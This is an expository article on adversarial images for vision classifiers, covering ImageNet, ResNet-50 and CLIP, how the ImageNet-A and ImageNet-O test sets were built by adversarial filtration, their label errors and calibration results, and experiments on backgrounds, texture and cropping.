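# Adversarial images that defeat capable vision models

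## Image classifiers, accuracy and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that identifies what a photograph shows by choosing a name from a list. An adversarial example is an input selected or altered to make the classifier get it wrong, usually one that a person would still recognise. In 2015 researchers announced a classifier that made fewer errors than a trained person on the field's standard test, yet classifiers of that quality misclassify many adversarial examples. Researchers therefore distinguish capability, which is how well a model does on ordinary test data, from robustness, which is how well it keeps its accuracy when inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. Whether greater capability brings greater robustness has to be measured, and the answer depends on how the images were chosen.

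### From pixels to a label

A photograph reaches the classifier as a list of numbers. Many networks take a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps reduce these to one score for each class on the list. The scores have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* to each score and divides by the total:

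$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here is the calculation for an imaginary classifier with three classes.

| Class | Score | *e* to the score | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Candle | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The label is the class with the highest score, "dog", and 0.66 is the model's confidence in it. If a change to the picture raised only the cat score, from 1.0 to 2.1, the label would become "cat", with a confidence of 0.49. High confidence means only that one score is well above the rest. Softmax has no output for "none of these", so a photograph of a teapot would still produce three numbers that add up to 1, and one of them could be close to 1.

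Developers train the network to produce the scores rather than writing the rules by hand. They run labelled photographs through it, compute a loss (a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct class falls), and adjust the network's internal numbers in small steps that reduce the average loss over the training images.

### ImageNet and ResNet-50

Most of the photographs came from ImageNet, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories. An annual competition began in 2010 on a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, and "ImageNet" now usually means that subset. Its classes include letter openers, restaurants and more than a hundred breeds of dog. The simplest measure of success is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class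 matches the recorded label. The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the five highest-scoring classes. The winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers ended the competition.

The 2015 winner was a residual network, or ResNet. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding layers could make a network less accurate. A plain 34-layer network had a higher top-1 error than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), and did worse even on its own training images. They fixed this with shortcuts that add the input of each small group of layers to its output, so the group only has to learn a correction. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error dropped to 25.03%. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, has a top-1 accuracy of about 76% in its original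 form, and became the standard classifier for researchers at the time.

### What "superhuman" left out

Ten months before ResNet, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, below the human figure of 5.1%. The paper called this the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge.

The 5.1% human error rate comes from one annotator, who, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, picking up to five classes for each with 13 sample photographs of every class on the screen. A second annotator practised on 100 images and had an error rate of 12.0% on 258. Human performance on this test depended largely on how long the person had studied the list of classes. Of the first annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and 24% came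 from not realising that the right class was an option. About a fifth of the errors made by GoogLeNet, the best network of 2014, involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the annotator's errors, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warned that its result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

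The 2015 comparison also kept the source of the photographs fixed, so it involved almost no distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) introduced a small shift. They tested five trained people and a range of models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a later test set collected by a process close to the original. Because about 18% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one correct label, they accepted any label that expert reviewers had approved. ResNet-50 scored 84.2% on the old images and 75.7% on the new ones. The strongest model, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. All five people scored within one percentage point of their score on the old ones.

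The five people had co-written the paper, and three of them had seen the test images while reviewing labels, though they then avoided the data for six months. The other two had never seen the images, and their accuracy fell just as little (from 95.7% to 94.8% and from 97.3% to 96.5%), so memory does not explain the result. Nobody had chosen the new photographs to fool the models, but every model still lost accuracy.

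### Classifying with words

The classifiers described so far have a list of classes built into their last layer. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, needs no such list. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known early example, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector. Training adjusts the networks so that the two vectors point in similar directions when the image and text belong together, and in different directions when they do not.

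To classify a photograph with CLIP, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog." CLIP computes the cosine similarity between its vectors for the image and each sentence (1 means that the two vectors point the same way), multiplies each similarity by a scale factor and applies softmax. With a factor of 100, the highest that Radford and colleagues allowed, similarities of 0.28 and 0.24 become scores of 28 and 24, which softmax converts to 98% and 2%. The wording of the sentences matters. For example, ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, so the user has to add more than the word "crane" to distinguish them.

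This is zero-shot classification, meaning that the model was not trained on the test's own labelled examples. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

Other vision-language models answer questions in sentences. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder processes the image, a language model generates the reply, and a small network connects the two. Testing such a model as a classifier requires asking it a question and judging whether its answer names the right thing.

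### Selected photographs and computed changes

Researchers can either find images that defeat a model or make them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected real, unaltered photographs that people could recognise but ResNet-50 got wrong, and released them as a test set called ImageNet-A. To make such an image, researchers start with one that the model gets right and compute a perturbation, a change to the pixel values limited in size by a budget written ε, usually using the model's derivatives. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, counts an attack as successful if the top-scoring class for the changed image differs from that for the original.

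A selected photograph tests a model under distribution shift, because it can differ from the training pictures in many ways at once, such as an odd angle, clutter or an unfamiliar background. A picture with a small perturbation looks the same to a person as the original, so any change in the model's scores comes from something people ignore. Some papers, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), use "adversarial example" only for perturbed images. The wider use, which covers both kinds, follows Hendrycks and colleagues.

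*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces attacks on classifiers to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a filter and leave the message readable. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network and image they tried, they could find an altered version that was hard to tell from the original but that the network misclassified. In one set, altered photographs of quite different things were all classified as "ostrich". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much faster way to compute the changes. They compared networks that do well on ordinary tests to a "Potemkin village", because such networks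 work well on naturally occurring data but can fail on other inputs.

### Average error and worst-case error

Two lines of notation express the distinction behind that remark. Let *f*(*x*) be the label the model gives image *x*, *y* the correct label, and δ a perturbation.

$$\text{average error} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x)\neq y\,\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case error} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x+\delta)\neq y \ \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

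Average error counts the unaltered images that the model gets wrong. Worst-case error counts the images that the model gets wrong under at least one allowed pixel change δ. Since δ can be zero, worst-case error is never smaller than average error. For selected photographs, the search covers a pool of real pictures of the same object instead of pixel changes.

A model's average error and its worst-case error under small changes to the input are only loosely related. Suppose that inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the correct label is always "cat", and that the model answers "dog" only on 1,000 intervals, each a billionth wide, centred at 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.0025 and so on. The intervals cover a millionth of the line, so the average error is one in a million. But every input is within 0.0005 of the centre of an interval, so if an adversary can shift inputs by up to 0.0005,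 the worst-case error is 100%.

In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a small network for reading handwritten digits had an error of 1.64% on its test set. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, but changes computed to mislead the network caused errors on every one of them, even though they averaged only 0.058. Ordinary testing draws images at random, so it almost never includes the images that cause these errors, whereas an attacker searches for them.

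The slivers were deliberately spaced to be near everything, but in spaces with many dimensions, a real model's mistakes can be close to most inputs even if they are clustered together. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet a search along the surface from a typical point on the inner sphere found a misclassified point at an average distance of 0.18. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

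They also proved a limit for this task that holds for any model. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million it comes to 0.23. Cutting the average error by a factor of 100,000 therefore little more than doubles the distance that an attacker has to cover.

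On the spheres, a large reduction in errors brings only a small gain in robustness, unless the errors disappear altogether. A simpler network with unlimited fresh training data did reach a perfect solution. But when Gilmer and colleagues started that network at a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss, which the training was designed to reduce, continued to fall while the worst case got worse, and adversarial examples returned within 1,000 steps.

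The proof covers spheres, which are far more regular than photographs. Biggio and Roli sketch another possibility, in which one of two classifiers is more accurate on clean images but loses that advantage as the perturbations grow. Neither the theorem nor the sketch can settle how image models behave. Average error on ordinary photographs has fallen a long way from ResNet-50 to the vision-language models of 2026, but it is still unclear whether error on images chosen to defeat the model has fallen too.

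## How photographs are selected to defeat a classifier

The best-known photographs chosen to defeat a classifier are the 7,500 in ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues found them by adversarial filtration. They gathered a large pool of candidate images, ran a model called the filter model on all of them, and discarded every image it classified correctly. They used ResNet-50 as the filter model because many other researchers used it. Which images remain also depends on what goes into the pool and how strictly the researchers define a mistake.

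### Choosing the classes

People also confuse many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals little about a model. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted egregious errors, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, so they kept only 200 classes. They dropped rare classes ("snow leopard"), classes whose objects had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral") and classes that usually appear in the background ("valley"). They also broke up groups of overlapping classes, for example by keeping "bee" but dropping "honeycomb", "bee house" and "bee eater".

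The 200 classes still cover most of ImageNet's broad categories, from stingrays to acorns. Some similar classes remain, including three kinds of butterfly, and "go-kart" and "golfcart", so some mistakes on ImageNet-A are more understandable than the one involving the cat and the candle.

A classifier trained on all 1,000 classes can be tested without retraining. The tester reads only the scores for the 200 relevant classes and takes the highest as the label. Having fewer wrong answers to choose from makes the task easier in one way, and random guessing would get 0.5% right. The restriction also means that cars and vans are often labelled "limousine", because the list has no class for ordinary cars.

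### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Most of the animal pictures came from iNaturalist, a website where members post and identify photographs of wildlife. Flickr supplied pictures of objects that its users had tagged. In the 2019 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues said they relied on labels that people had typed in because a search engine ranks pictures with its own neural network, so it might leave out the pictures that such networks fail on. The later account, which Basart co-wrote, adds the search engine DuckDuckGo to the sources, so part of the pool may have this bias.

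The pool of photographs had to be large. According to Basart, if the team had started from ImageNet's own test images, some classes would have had none left after the first round of filtering. In a later experiment that supports this, Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) applied nearly the same rule, with one filter model instead of two, to the 10,000 ordinary validation images of the 200 classes. Only 2.3% passed, or little more than one image per class on average.

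Hendrycks and colleagues used two versions of ResNet-50 as filters. One had extra training on just the 200 classes, and the other was the usual 1,000-class network with the other 800 scores ignored. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary images. Each looked at ten crops of every picture (the usual ten are the four corners and the centre, plus their mirror images). If either model got any crop right, the picture was out. It was also out if either model had more than 15% confidence in the correct class. Writing *m* for the model, *c* for the crop, *y* for the correct class and *p* for the softmax output, an image *x* stayed in the pool only if

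$$\arg\max_k \, p_m(k \mid x_c) \neq y \ \text{ for every } m \text{ and } c, \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_m(y \mid x) \le 0.15 \ \text{ for both } m$$

The filter models therefore had twenty chances to recognise each object. If nineteen attempts at a dragonfly gave "banana" and one tight crop gave "dragonfly", the picture would be removed. The 15% limit also removes near misses. If a model had 40% confidence in "mantis" and 30% in "dragonfly", its answer would be wrong, but the picture would still be removed because 30% is over the limit.

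The filters made some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, so often that these examples could have dominated the dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore made a shortlist in which each confusion appeared at most 15 times.

Graduate students then spent several months picking the final images by hand. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from more than one class, so the students memorised the list of classes to spot a second object. They accepted a picture only if it showed a recognisable example of the right class and nothing from any other class on the list.

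Hendrycks and colleagues give the counts for dragonflies:

| Stage | Images left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| After the ResNet-50 filters | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| On the shortlist | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one in a thousand downloaded pictures reached the dataset. Hundreds more on the shortlist would have qualified, so the dataset's size depended on how many the team wanted as well as how many existed. ResNet-50 must have given the 1,452 dragonfly pictures at least 97 different wrong labels, since at most 15 could share the same one.

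A model that gets 2% of ImageNet-A's dragonflies right might still recognise most dragonfly photographs, since the filters discarded 89% of the pool. The score measures performance on deliberately selected pictures and is little guide to how common such pictures are.

### Filtration in language datasets

Language researchers were already filtering test questions in a similar way, for datasets such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They were worried about shortcuts, cues that predict the answer without being part of what the question is about. For instance, if the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test tended to contain the word "never", a program could score well without reading the questions. Discarding the questions that a model answers easily removes many that contain such cues.

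Basart points out that filtration for language usually removes only the easiest examples, while ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest. Basart also notes a difference in transfer, which is whether examples selected against one model defeat another. The ImageNet-A photographs defeat both weaker and stronger models, but questions filtered with AFLite, the most widely used method for language, do not reliably defeat models weaker than the filter.

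Language researchers were also the first to find a drawback to filtering for difficulty. Guo cites earlier work showing that filtered language datasets tend to keep questions on which human annotators agree less often. A photograph, like a question, can defeat a model because it is hard, but also because it is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong.

### Wrong labels among the survivors

If a picture of a wasp is labelled "bee", a model that correctly answers "wasp" is marked wrong, and the picture passes the filter. Guo measured this effect with ImageNet's validation images, which have since been carefully relabelled. In the 200 classes, 6.5% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 24.1% among the images that survived the ImageNet-A rule. A mislabelled image was therefore about four and a half times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

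That experiment stopped before the selection by hand, which could have removed the bad labels. Two later checks used the published ImageNet-A images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels with the answers of two recent vision-language models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. The models gave the same answer for 3,541 of the 7,500 images, and that answer contradicted the label in 14.8% of those cases. On relabelled ImageNet pictures from the same classes, shared answers were wrong 2.57% of the time. If bad labels account for the difference, at least 433 images (5.8% of the set) are mislabelled.

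The calculation assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary pictures, which is doubtful for unusually difficult images. Guo's second check avoids this problem because it relied on a person who had not seen any model's answers. The annotator looked at 200 images and reached a decision on 140, of which 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). The other 60 were unclear, so the true share of wrong labels in the sample could be from 7% to 37%.

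Ten per cent is no worse than ImageNet as a whole, where Guo puts the share of wrong labels at 11.1%. The students seem to have removed most of the mislabelled pictures that the filters let through. Even by the highest of these estimates, most of the labels are correct, so bad labels cannot explain why classifiers get nearly everything in ImageNet-A wrong.

### First scores

The two filter models score close to zero on ImageNet-A by construction, so the more informative results come from other networks. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DenseNet-121, which has a different design and played no part in the filtering, classified about 2% of the images correctly. Classifiers usually reach 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. They also trained a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, from scratch on only those classes, and it scored 89.22% on the ordinary test images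 and 1.31% on ImageNet-A. A new ResNet-50, trained separately from the filter models, reached 2.17%. These results show that the photographs also defeat networks that weren't used to select them, although the choice of filter model still affects how different networks compare on the set.

If about 10% of the set's labels are wrong, as Guo's annotator found, a person who recognised every object would score only around 90%. Most people might score somewhat lower, because the students who judged whether an object was recognisable knew which class the pictures had been collected for, and a dragonfly is easier to see when you expect one. A person who scored well below 90% would still be far ahead of these first models, but a few points would matter in a comparison with a model that scored 85%.

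### Confidence on ImageNet-A

A wrong answer does less harm if the model has low confidence in it, because a system can pass doubtful pictures to a person. This works only if confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. The calibration error measures the typical gap between the two. With *C* for the confidence, *Y* for the correct class and *Ŷ* for the model's answer, it is

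$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\Big[\big(\Pr(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c\big)^2\Big]}$$

A model that had 50% confidence in every answer and got 2% of them right would have a calibration error of 48%. In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues plot calibration errors on ImageNet-A that are all above 30%. In the 2019 paper, a ResNet-50 labeled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained neither a pumpkin nor a carved face. The filters did not require such overconfidence, because they capped confidence in the right class at 15% but set no minimum for any wrong class. A picture could pass even if the model spread its confidence thinly over many labels.

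A badly calibrated model can still be useful if its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on only the images it was most confident about, such as the top 10%. They repeated this for every percentage up to 100 and averaged the results. If confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, accuracy on the top few per cent would be high even for a poor classifier. All the averages they plot are below 20%, so having these models abstain when their confidence was low would not have made them reliable on ImageNet-A.

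### ImageNet-O: pictures with no right answer

Every picture in ImageNet-A belongs to a class the model has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues also released ImageNet-O, a companion set of 2,000 pictures that belong to none of the model's 1,000 classes. Examples include a photosphere (the visible surface of a star) and verdigris (the green crust that forms on copper). A standard classifier can do no better with these pictures than assign low confidence to every class.

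To build the set, they removed the 1,000 standard classes from the full ImageNet collection of more than 20,000 categories. From the rest, they kept pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence, and again made the final selection by hand. Earlier tests of this kind had used random noise, close-ups of textures or scenes from other datasets, which a model might tell apart from the standard classes by their general look. The full ImageNet collection was gathered in the same way as the standard classes, so its pictures differ mainly in what they show.

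The team did not test models with an extra "background" class for everything else. Basart explains that ImageNet has no such class, and that background classes were poor at separating unfamiliar objects from familiar ones in Basart's other experiments.

The test mixes the 2,000 pictures with ordinary validation images from 200 of the standard classes. At 50 images per class, that makes 10,000. A detector flags every picture for which the classifier's confidence is below some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really come from ImageNet-O, and recall is the share of ImageNet-O that the detector flags:

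$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{ImageNet-O pictures flagged}}{\text{all pictures flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{ImageNet-O pictures flagged}}{2{,}000}$$

Suppose a threshold flags 1,200 pictures, of which 200 come from ImageNet-O. Precision is then 16.7% and recall is 10%. Raising the threshold flags more pictures, which increases recall and usually lowers precision. The score, known as AUPR, is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%. One that flags pictures at random has a precision of about 2,000 in 12,000 at every threshold, so it scores 16.67%. A detector that ranks the pictures in exactly the wrong order gets the lowest possible score, about 9%.

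These are some of the results that Hendrycks and colleagues published for the two sets:

| Model | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 16.67% |
| AlexNet | 1.77% | 15.44% |
| VGG-16 | 2.63% | 16.58% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% | 16.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% | 16.20% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.00% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

AlexNet, VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 all did slightly worse than chance on ImageNet-O, so their low confidence was not a sign that a picture showed something unfamiliar. ResNet-50 would have scored much lower if it were not also highly confident about most ordinary pictures, which makes its confidence on them overlap with its confidence on ImageNet-O. Of the 27 models listed, DeiT-base, a later network, did best on both sets, but its ImageNet-O score was still much closer to chance than to perfect.

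Changing how pictures were flagged or how the networks were trained did not help much. Flagging pictures by the highest raw score before softmax changed DenseNet-121's result from 16.1% to 15.8% and a large ResNeXt's from 20.5% to 20.6%, and was slightly worse on average across more than ten models. Training a ResNet with a separate output for its own confidence gave 14.3%. Training one to recognise how far a picture had been rotated, which had helped in earlier work on unfamiliar objects, left the result at 16.2%.

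### Flaws in ImageNet-O and later results

Flaws in the test cause some of the low scores. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random ImageNet-O pictures and found that 20.2% contained an object from one of the 1,000 standard classes, leaving aside unclear cases. Some categories overlap in meaning, such as "pickle" in the full ImageNet and "cucumber" in the standard list. In other pictures, an object from a standard class appears in the background.

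Contamination of this kind penalises good models most. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example from one of the test sets they examined, a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A vision transformer, a stronger network than ResNet-50, recognised the oranges with high confidence. "Orange" is a standard class, so the answer was right, but the test counted it as a failure to detect an unfamiliar picture. ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the picture "squirrel monkey", but the test counted this as a success because its confidence was low.

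More recent detectors do far better on ImageNet-O. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on a strong network called EVA02-L. The best method measures how far a picture's features, the numbers the network computes to describe its content, are from those of the training images, and does not use the softmax confidence. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, it wrongly accepted 18.0% of ImageNet-O. It also ranked a random ordinary picture as more familiar than a random ImageNet-O picture 95.8% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This last figure is not an AUPR, so it cannot be compared with the scores in the table.

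Another problem with the comparison is that EVA02-L's training probably included many of the "unfamiliar" objects. ImageNet-O comes from the full ImageNet collection, and EVA02-L had trained on nearly all of that collection before its final training on the 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues advised against testing models trained on the full collection because the task becomes trivial. Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a new test from 655 pictures in ImageNet's own validation set that turned out to belong to none of the 1,000 classes. EVA02-L wrongly accepted 65.0% of these, even with the best of the 21 methods.

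## What misleads classifiers in the selected photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their students could classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Early networks classified only a few per cent correctly, so they were either relying on cues that are misleading in these pictures or missing cues that people use. The team looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described the mistakes they saw. Other researchers then tested some of the possible causes by changing one thing about the pictures, such as the background, and counting how many labels became correct.

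### Tricycles, nails and a swimming alligator

Some mistakes seem to come from overgeneralising shapes. Networks applied the label "tricycle" to bicycles and circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators. They could also mistake thin lines spreading from a point for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. Hendrycks and colleagues took misclassified dragonflies as a sign that networks also rely too heavily on colour and texture.

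Classifiers mislabeled other pictures as objects that often appear near what the pictures show. Wood led to the label "nail", snow to "shovel", a dumpster to "garbage truck" and a leafy branch to "white-headed capuchin", a monkey.

Pictures of an American alligator swimming fit none of these patterns. Their labels changed erratically from frame to frame and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel", which have little in common with one another or with an alligator.

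People made all of these interpretations after seeing the wrong label. A network that labels a plank "nail" may associate wood with nails, or it may be responding to a dark knot in the wood. Researchers have to alter the picture to tell such explanations apart.

### Shortcuts and textures

Image classifiers, like programs that answer multiple-choice questions, can learn shortcuts, because training reinforces any cue that predicts the label. Following a 2020 argument by Robert Geirhos and others, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of cows, which often stand on green pasture in photographs. A network can reduce its loss by raising the "cow" score whenever it detects pasture. Ordinary testing will not reveal this, because the cows in the test photographs also tend to stand on pasture. The shortcut fails when a cow is on a beach or a different animal is on pasture.

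In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) masked the main object in ordinary ImageNet photographs to test how much the background reveals. ResNet-50 still gave the hidden object's label for 6.2% of them, about 60 times the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes, though the mask's outline may have helped a little by showing the object's proportions. When they masked the background instead, accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 75.8% on the whole pictures. On ordinary photographs, ResNet-50 therefore gets some information from the background but far more from the object.

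Texture can also be a shortcut. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, recognise objects mainly by shape, as many researchers then believed. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures in which shape and texture disagree. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and its next choices were a lemur called the indri and a black swan. It gave a close-up of elephant skin, with no outline of an animal, the same label with 81.4% confidence. People tested on the conflicting pictures mostly went by shape.

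Geirhos and Michaelis then trained the same kind of network on a stylised version of ImageNet, in which texture was no longer a reliable guide to the label, and the network learned to use shape. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, and the design of ResNet-50 did not make it unavoidable. Work by Wieland Brendel and others, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, supports this by showing that networks with no information about how the regions of a picture fit together can be competitive on the ordinary ImageNet test.

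A cat with elephant skin is an artificial case, though. Shape and texture agree in most photographs, so the experiment shows which cue these networks relied on when the two conflicted, but not how many of the errors on ImageNet-A come from texture.

### Cutting away the background

The background is easier to test, because a researcher can remove it. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) first compares ImageNet-A with ordinary ImageNet pictures. The objects in ImageNet-A were often smaller, had more clutter around them, and appeared in stranger places. For example, ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, but some in ImageNet-A are on the shore or in the air.

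The researchers also ran a ResNeXt-50 on 100 random ImageNet-A pictures and used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a given label. The network got 6 of the 100 right. In about 70% of the others, the area highlighted for the wrong label did not overlap the object. For example, the network labelled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" with 72.8% confidence, and Grad-CAM highlighted the bridge. When the researchers applied Grad-CAM to the correct label instead, it often highlighted the right part of the picture. The network had apparently detected something useful there, but other parts of the scene outweighed it.

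Li and colleagues next tried object detectors, which propose rectangles that might contain an object and classify each one. For each picture, they used the label given with the highest confidence in any rectangle. Because detectors also work with larger images, they ran most of the plain classifiers at the larger size as well. Finally, ten volunteers cropped the objects by hand, discarding 127 pictures that showed objects from several classes or that they could not recognise even when they knew the label. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A under each condition.

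| Network | Whole picture | Whole picture, enlarged | Inside a detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 7.4% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | – | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | – | 54.0% | 59.6% |

(EfficientNet-B7 already used large images. AdvProp is a training method that adds perturbed pictures to the ordinary ones.)

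ResNet-50 was almost certain to improve when people cropped the photographs around the objects, because it was the model used to filter them, but the other networks also gained 11 to 29 percentage points. The detectors achieved some of that gain without human help at test time, although most of them had extra training on pictures in which people had drawn boxes around the objects.

Cropping a picture also enlarges the object, because the network's input is a fixed size. A fox 56 pixels wide in the original might be 224 pixels wide after cropping. To separate the effect of size from that of removing the background, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the cropped objects at close to their original size. It got 16.9% right, and 25.2% when they enlarged the crops as usual. They credit about 17 points mainly to the missing background and the other 8 mainly to size. The 17-point estimate may be too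 low, since some of the crops were 28 pixels wide or less, far smaller than anything ResNet-50 normally processes. On the 868 crops at the 28-pixel size, accuracy rose from 7.6% to 27.5% when the researchers doubled the width and height.

### 324 ways to frame a picture

Taesiri and colleagues studied framing more systematically. The usual preparation for an ImageNet classifier resizes a picture's shorter side to 256 pixels and then keeps the central 224 by 224 square. If the shorter side is resized to 448 pixels instead, the square covers a much smaller part of the scene, and the object in it is larger. This zoom raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%, with no retraining and no information about where the object was.

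The objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the middle of the picture. The researchers divided each picture into a grid of nine cells and tested crops centred on each cell. For ResNet-50, the central crop scored about 25 points higher than the worst of the others on ImageNet-A, but only 1 to 5 points higher on most of the other test sets. A model could therefore score higher on ImageNet-A by giving more weight to the centre of the picture, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

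Each picture had 324 versions, one for each combination of 36 sizes and nine positions. Taesiri and colleagues counted a picture as solved if the network classified at least one version correctly. By that count, ResNet-50 solved 66.68% of ImageNet-A, so framing alone might seem to explain two-thirds of its failures.

That figure flatters the network, because 324 attempts are a lot when there are only 200 classes. Someone who guessed at random and never repeated a guess would find the right class every time, which is why the paper gives the chance level as 100%. Even if each guess were independent, so that repeats were possible, the chance of at least one hit would be

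$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^{324}\approx 0.80$$

ResNet-50 did worse than random guessing because its answers for different crops of the same picture tend to be alike, whereas random guesses are spread over the whole list of labels. With only the 36 most useful crops, chance falls to 18%, but ResNet-50 still solved 55.68% of the pictures. However, the researchers used the correct labels to choose those crops, so this figure is also an overestimate.

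A classifier in use has to settle on one answer without knowing which crop is best. A simple rule is to try many zoomed-in crops and accept the label that has the highest confidence in any of them. These are the results on ImageNet-A for four networks, including a vision transformer (ViT-B/32) and a version of CLIP:

| Network | Standard crop | Most confident zoomed-in crop | At least one of 324 correct |
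|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 4.7% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 16.1% | 66.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 78.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3% | 76.6% | 98.5% |

The rule recovered about 16 points for ResNet-50, close to the gain from zooming in on the centre and far short of 66.7%.

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, AlexNet (from 2012) solved 90% when given all 324 versions of each picture. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that later networks may owe much of their progress to finding the right part of the picture rather than describing it better. But with the same 324 attempts at each ImageNet-A picture, AlexNet solved 42% and CLIP 98%, so CLIP must also be better at recognising what is in the crop.

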